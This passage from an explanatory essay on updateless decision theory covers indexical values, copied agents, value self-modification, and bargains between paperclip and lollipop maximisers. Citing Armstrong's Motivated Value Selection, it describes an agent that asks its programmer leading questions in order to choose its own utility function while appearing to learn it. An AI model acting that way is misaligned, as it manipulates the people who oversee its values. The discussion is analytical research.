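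The objection is less serious for problems like the choice between plans A and B, where even an updateless agent's policy makes good use of evidence. It is most serious in cases like Lizard World, where the agent's response to evidence affects payoffs in worlds it has ruled out. Wyeth grants that a carefully constructed prior might make nearly all commitments look bad until the agent is intelligent enough to choose them well, but he doesn't know of such a prior.

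As an alternative, he suggests an evidential agent that uses everything it currently knows to choose its future policy and binds itself to it. The result is often called "Son of EDT". Like other updating agents, it commits itself to paying Omega only if, before the coin toss, it expects the offer. It would do about as well as an updateless agent on problems it had anticipated, and its commitments would reflect what it had learned by the time it made them.

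Such an agent wants to modify itself, perhaps many times, and Wyeth admits that its final policy might be hard to understand. It could also start modifying itself as soon as it exists, when it knows almost nothing. It would then have many of the same problems as an updateless agent with a bad prior. He thinks the danger may be smaller for mathematical mistakes, because the agent might have to do a lot of mathematics before concluding that it should modify itself.

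## What if the agent's values refer to itself, or are not yet known to it?

Every agent discussed so far has a utility function that assigns a number to each complete history of the world. Many ordinary values don't fit this description because they are *indexical*, meaning that they refer to the holder's own position in the history, as "my pleasure" and "what happens to this copy" do. Two people who each want pleasure for themselves can agree on every fact about a history and still score it differently.

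### One agent becomes two

Suppose a machine is about to copy an agent that cares only about its own pleasure. The two copies will wake up in separate rooms, and each will be able to give up 1 unit of pleasure so that the other gains 10. Before the copying, the agent has no reason to favor either room, so it wants both copies to give, which would leave each 9 units better off. But once a copy wakes up, it cares only about the pleasure in its own room. Giving would lose it 1 unit whatever the other copy does, so both copies refuse and neither gains anything.

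The earlier agent can foresee this, so it would accept a loss of up to 9 per copy for a change that made each copy care about the other. A small change is enough, because a copy will give if it values the other's pleasure more than a tenth as much as its own.

Selfish copies might still cooperate without rewriting their utility functions. *Can you control the past?* considers a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself and faces a perfect copy of itself. If both copies receive the same inputs, they must make the same choice. A copy that takes this into account gets 9 if both give and 0 if both refuse, so it gives.

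This solution works only if both copies face the same choice. In the discussion under *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011), Wei Dai described a case in which only one copy chooses, between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 for the other. A selfish copy takes the 1. Before the copying, the agent would have preferred the 2, so it has a reason to modify itself first.

Suppose the machine picks a copy at random and asks only that copy to give up 1 so that the other gains 10, the same stakes as earlier. Before the copying, the agent values the policy of giving at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. This is counterfactual mugging at a tenth of the stakes, except that the one who gains is a real copy instead of a self in a branch that never happened. The copies can't solve the problem by trading, because the copy that isn't asked has nothing to offer.

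### Is the rewrite already built in?

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai lists indexical values first among the open problems. Such values are not *reflectively consistent*, so an agent that has them would want to change them. Updateless decision theory "solves" this problem, in Dai's scare quotes, by assuming that the agent has no indexical values.

Updateless decision theory defines a utility function as one that takes a history and returns a single number. Suppose two copies of an agent each value "my pleasure", and copy 1 gives up 1 unit so that copy 2 gains 10. Copy 1 scores that history at −1 and copy 2 scores it at 10, and no function of the history alone can return both. An updateless agent therefore can't value "my pleasure" and has to value something like "the pleasure in room 1 plus the pleasure in room 2".

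Dai points out that a fixed function can still favor one copy, as long as the favoritism doesn't change with what the agent observes. Suppose pleasure in room 1 counts 20 times as much as pleasure in room 2. Copy 1 then refuses to give, since giving is worth −20 + 10 = −10, and copy 2 gives, since giving is worth −1 + 200 = 199. Copy 2 doesn't object, because it also cares more about room 1.

If the assumptions of the dominance argument hold, an agent whose values don't refer to itself has no need to rewrite its utility function. But an agent that values "my pleasure" has to replace that value before the argument applies to it, and the replacement has the same effect on the agent's copies as rewriting the utility function. So updateless decision theory describes the agent after this change, and doesn't show that an agent with indexical values can avoid making it.

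One could object that the agent isn't changing its values. It cares about both rooms before and after the copying, so it has only prevented the copying from changing what it values. Paul Christiano has argued that this dispute is mostly about words. He imagines that a bell may ring at 8 a.m. At 7 a.m. he cares equally about the Paul who will hear it and the Paul who won't. Once he has heard it, he would much rather the other Paul stubbed his toe than stub his own. Now suppose a machine copies him at 7 a.m. and sends the copies to two cities, only one of which has a bell. The Paul about to be copied knows all the facts and cares about both copies, so in this case his equal concern can't be explained by saying that he cares only about himself and doesn't know which Paul he is. For Christiano, it makes no difference whether we say that his preferences changed or that they always referred to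 "the real me" and the meaning of that phrase changed.

On this view, much of the apparent dispute about how to decide is a dispute about what to value. After Omega's coin lands heads, only the updateless agent still cares about the tails outcome. But removing indexical values isn't enough to make an updating agent stable, because one that values the total number of dollars in the world also refuses to pay Omega after seeing heads.

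### Choosing the replacement

"My dollars" has more than one natural replacement. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin and makes one copy of an agent on heads and two on tails. Without knowing the result, each copy can pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the coin landed tails.

| What the agent values | Heads | Tails | Expected value of buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain of all copies | −$0.60 | $0.80 | $0.10 |
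| Average gain per copy | −$0.60 | $0.40 | −$0.10 |

An agent that cares about the total buys the ticket, and one that cares about the average refuses, although they agree about the coin and about how many copies there will be. The original value, "my dollars", doesn't settle which to use. *Anthropic decision theory* (Armstrong, 2011) argues that in problems like this the right decision depends on whether the agents are selfish or altruistic towards each other. Dai asks where such preferences are supposed to come from if they replace what people used to treat as questions of probability.

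In his 2011 essay, Dai compared three designs for a selfish agent:

- An agent can value what it perceives, such as a reward signal.
- It can have a fixed utility function that contains a detailed description of itself.
- It can start out caring about everyone and, after each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

Only the agent with the built-in description is reflectively consistent. The other two refuse to pay Omega. People aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves, so Dai thought that if people are selfish, they probably have, or once had, one of the unstable designs. A commenter replied that a pointer could replace the description, just as a computer can store a file's location without storing its contents.

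An agent whose concern narrows with each observation could stabilise itself by freezing its current values, which is the best change by its present utility function. It would still refuse to pay Omega over a coin it had already seen, but it would pay over any coin it saw later. Dai suggested that a person might instead see the narrowing as a mistake and rewind their values to what they were before. Someone who rewound past their first observation would no longer be selfish.

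An agent might prefer its copies to remain selfish if it valued selfishness for its own sake. Otherwise, one of Dai's readers argued, it will want both copies to care about whatever it cared about before the copying.

### What the later self owes the earlier one

Some philosophers deny that the copies make any mistake by refusing. DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* defends time-slice rationality, a view he takes from the philosopher Brian Hedden. On this view, an agent's earlier and later selves are separate decision-makers, even if they share all their values. What is rational for the later self depends on its own evidence. It has no more duty to carry out the earlier self's plan than other people have to follow a social norm that someone has endorsed.

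DiGiovanni agrees that the earlier self should bind the later one if it can, but he thinks that an intention alone doesn't bind anyone. This strengthens the case for a rewrite. If having been best under the prior isn't enough to make a copy follow a policy, the earlier agent has to change what the copy wants or block the choice in some other way.

He also objects that people use updateless arguments even where no earlier self existed who could have wanted to bind anyone. In such cases, an updateless agent would have to reason from a point of view that nobody ever had. For example, if a factory builds two identical selfish agents and puts them in the two rooms, neither has a past in which it cared about both. Each would do better if both had been made less selfish, but no agent could have made that change.

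A rewrite can also harm the copies by their own standards. When the machine asks only one copy to give, that copy loses 1 and gains nothing it would have cared about without the rewrite. One reader of Christiano's argument thought that similar selves could often reach mutually beneficial deals without a rewrite, by the kind of reasoning that leads identical copies to cooperate. If so, much of what a rewrite adds is one-way transfers like the one above. Another reader compared fixing a later self's values to brainwashing someone into agreement. Christiano accepted that an agent should generally respect its successors' values as it respects other people's. But he thought cases like counterfactual mugging were unusually clear, because the earlier values are already a reasonable compromise between the selves the agent might become.

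### Stepping back to earlier preferences

The agent about to be copied knows what it wants, but Richard Ngo has asked what happens if an updateless agent reasons from a time before it knew this. In UDT2, the agent chooses its policy from an earlier state of belief but still judges that policy by its present utility function. Ngo found this suspicious, because if the agent goes back so far that it no longer knows who or where it is, it is unclear how it can know what it cares about.

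He tried several repairs. In one, the earlier reasoner chooses a policy that takes the later utility function as an input, aiming to score well on all the functions it might later have. But it would then have to add up scores from different functions, and there is no standard way to do this. Multiplying every score in one function by 1,000 leaves the preferences it represents unchanged but can make it dominate the total.

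The reasoner could instead choose the policy together with a rule for forming values, so that the policy does well according to the values the rule produces. Ngo soon withdrew this version. With no other constraint, the reasoner could pick a rule that produces values any policy would satisfy, much as the chess program sets its utility to 1.

In Ngo's final version, the agent also returns to an earlier set of preferences, including preferences about how its values should develop, and chooses the policy and the rule that best satisfy them. Those preferences may require the agent to change its present utility function. Ngo doubted that this was any stranger than requiring it to change its policy, since the agent's present values also came from some process. He thought this brought updateless decision theory closer to an ethical theory, and it made him suspicious of the whole idea of returning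 to an earlier agent and letting it make commitments.

### Paperclips and lollipops

Ngo's main example is a bargain. In world L, lollipops are easy to make and paperclips are hard. In world P, it is the other way round. A paperclip maximiser is in world L, where a lollipop maximiser approaches it. Before finding out which world they were in, the lollipop maximiser committed to giving all its resources to paperclip maximisers in world P if they would give it all of theirs in world L. It now asks the paperclip maximiser for its resources.

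Suppose each side has 100 units of resources. A unit makes 10 of the easy item or 1 of the hard item, and each world has a prior probability of 1/2.

| | Paperclips in world L | Paperclips in world P | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the bargain | 100 | 1,000 | 550 |
| Honour the bargain | 0 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

An updateless paperclip maximiser hands over its resources if its prior gave world P a probability above 1/11 and the lollipop maximiser's commitment really depended on the handover. It doesn't need to start liking lollipops, because handing over the resources is the best policy for making paperclips.

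Ngo thinks this is basically the same as deferring to worlds where the agent cares about easier things. We can make the comparison exact by supposing the agent knows it is in world L but doesn't yet know whether it will come to value paperclips or lollipops. Someone offers to double its resources if it comes to value lollipops, provided it would hand everything over if it came to value paperclips. Refusing is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 550, and accepting is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2,000 = 1,000, just as before.

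But these totals add paperclips to lollipops. If a paperclip is worth c lollipops under the agent's earlier preferences, the agent should accept only when c is below 10. In the original bargain, the agent needed only a probability because it was comparing paperclips with paperclips. Here it also needs an exchange rate between two things it might come to value, and neither later utility function can provide one.

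Once the agent has come to value paperclips, paying is a loss of 100 by its present utility function. If its earlier preferences determine what it should do, it should pay, and it could make sure that it does by rewriting its present function. But if it is updateless with respect to its earlier preferences, it can pay without the rewrite. It needs the rewrite only if its present function would otherwise control what it does.

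### Does the present function have a say?

Nesov replied that Ngo had misread the purpose of stepping back to an earlier state of belief, which is to preserve what the agent originally cared about. An agent that updates acts as though it no longer cared about possibilities it has ruled out. People developing UDT2 assumed that an agent's preferences never change and are separate from its knowledge. On that assumption, any difference between its present utility function and the original is a bug, and the agent should disregard the present one.

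Ngo answered that an updating agent stops considering the possibilities it has ruled out, which isn't the same as ceasing to care about them. Nesov thought the distinction made no practical difference, because nothing the agent does can reveal that it still cares. But he agreed that an agent that doesn't know its own preferences faces a further complication, which most work on updatelessness leaves out.

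Nesov's reply works for an agent whose designer gave it a complete utility function at the start. It helps less with people, who acquire most of their values as they grow up. A composer who goes back to her preferences at age three may find only a few simple wants and some tendency to learn from others. These include no early version of her views on harmony, and they don't determine which later values to preserve.

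### One more observation

Martín Soto argued that the theory doesn't need to change, because the agent can treat information about its values as one more observation. In the notation for UDT 1.1, it would look for the policy *f* that maximises

```
the sum over E and u of  M(f, E, u) × u(E)
```

where u ranges over the utility functions it might turn out to have, and M is now the joint probability of a history and a function under policy *f*. Its policy can include rows such as "on learning that I value paperclips, make paperclips". Following such a row isn't a rewrite, any more than taking an umbrella when it rains is.

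Ngo objected that nobody can simply observe their own utility function. The agent needs a rule that turns experiences into conclusions about its values, and someone has to choose that rule. Soto agreed and said the rule could be as general as "run a copy of me thinking about ethics". Once the agent has a rule, ordinary updateless reasoning applies to whatever it produces.

Soto himself doubted that this describes real agents, whose values develop along with their concepts and plans. He also worried that such an agent would give in to any possible self that cared about something easy enough to produce. Ngo didn't mind some such concessions, but thought it would be crazy to hand everything to a pain maximiser just because pain is easier to create than pleasure. Soto replied that an agent that purely maximises expected value must accept any such deal that is favorable given its beliefs. Ruling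 out the beliefs that lead to strange deals only moves the problem to how the agent forms its beliefs.

Soto's answer also depends on what the observation is evidence of. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) considers agents that learn their values from inputs such as a programmer's answers. An intelligent agent can predict these answers, so it may avoid asking a question, or word it to get the answer it wants.

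Suppose the agent is in world L with its 100 units and should be making either paperclips or lollipops. It values a paperclip, if it should be making paperclips, as much as a lollipop, if it should be making lollipops. It can ask its programmer which to make, and the programmer is equally likely to want either. The programmer answers a neutral question truthfully, but answers a leading question with "lollipops" nine times in ten, whichever the programmer wants.

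| What the answer does | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Gives evidence of a fixed fact about what to make | 550 | 500 |
| Decides what the agent should make | 550 | 910 |

If the answer is only evidence about the agent's values, the leading question is useless. The agent would make lollipops anyway and be right half the time, so it prefers to ask neutrally. If the answer determines the agent's values, the leading question is better, because it makes the agent likely to value whatever is easy to produce. The agent would then be choosing its own utility function while appearing to learn it.

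An updateless agent has this problem too, because asking the leading question is one of the policies it can choose. So Soto's reply works if there is a fact about the agent's values that its own actions can't change. If there isn't, the agent needs earlier preferences about how its values should form, as Ngo proposed.

### Why have a utility function at all?

Nesov has raised a more basic doubt about whether an updateless agent should have a utility function at all. The usual argument for maximising expected utility concerns agents that make many decisions. If their choices are inconsistent, someone can offer them a series of trades that leaves them worse off for certain, while consistent choices look like those of an agent with a utility function. But an ideal updateless agent makes only one decision, which is its choice of policy. That choice can't be inconsistent with any other, so the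 agent's preferences among policies could take almost any form.

For example, an agent could rank policies by their worst branch. In counterfactual mugging, the worst result is −$10 for paying and $0 for refusing, so the agent refuses. No series of trades can lead it into a certain loss, because accepting the whole series is itself a policy, and that policy's worst branch is worse than that of declining every trade. But in general this ranking doesn't maximise expected utility under any prior and utility function.

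Nesov suggests that utility functions come from updating agents, which act in many situations and need their actions to fit together. Such an agent can later become updateless and keep its utility function. But the reason it has that function then lies in its past, and its new way of choosing would not produce the same function again.

Another argument doesn't depend on the agent's past. If the agent thinks its preferences about one branch shouldn't depend on what happens in the others, then under some technical conditions it must rank policies by scoring each branch and adding the scores. Each score combines a probability and a utility, and the agent's choices reveal only their product, as with the agent that rescaled its utilities to correct its prior. The argument nearly derives expected utility maximisation from a single decision. But the agent has to accept the starting assumption, and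 not everyone does. One researcher in the discussion with Nesov defended updateless agents that may strictly prefer a mixture of two outcomes to either outcome alone, which an expected-utility maximiser never does.

The dominance argument holds even if the agent has no utility function. The proof of Theorem 1 uses expected utility only to show that a self-modifying policy and its effective policy are equally good. An agent that ranks the two equally by some other method still has no need to modify itself.

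The doubt is less serious for real agents, because they can't settle everything in one decision and so leave many choices to later selves. Those choices can clash. If one later self trades 10 paperclips for a lollipop and the next trades the lollipop back for 9 paperclips, the agent has lost a paperclip for nothing. Giving its later selves the same utility function is a simple way to prevent this.
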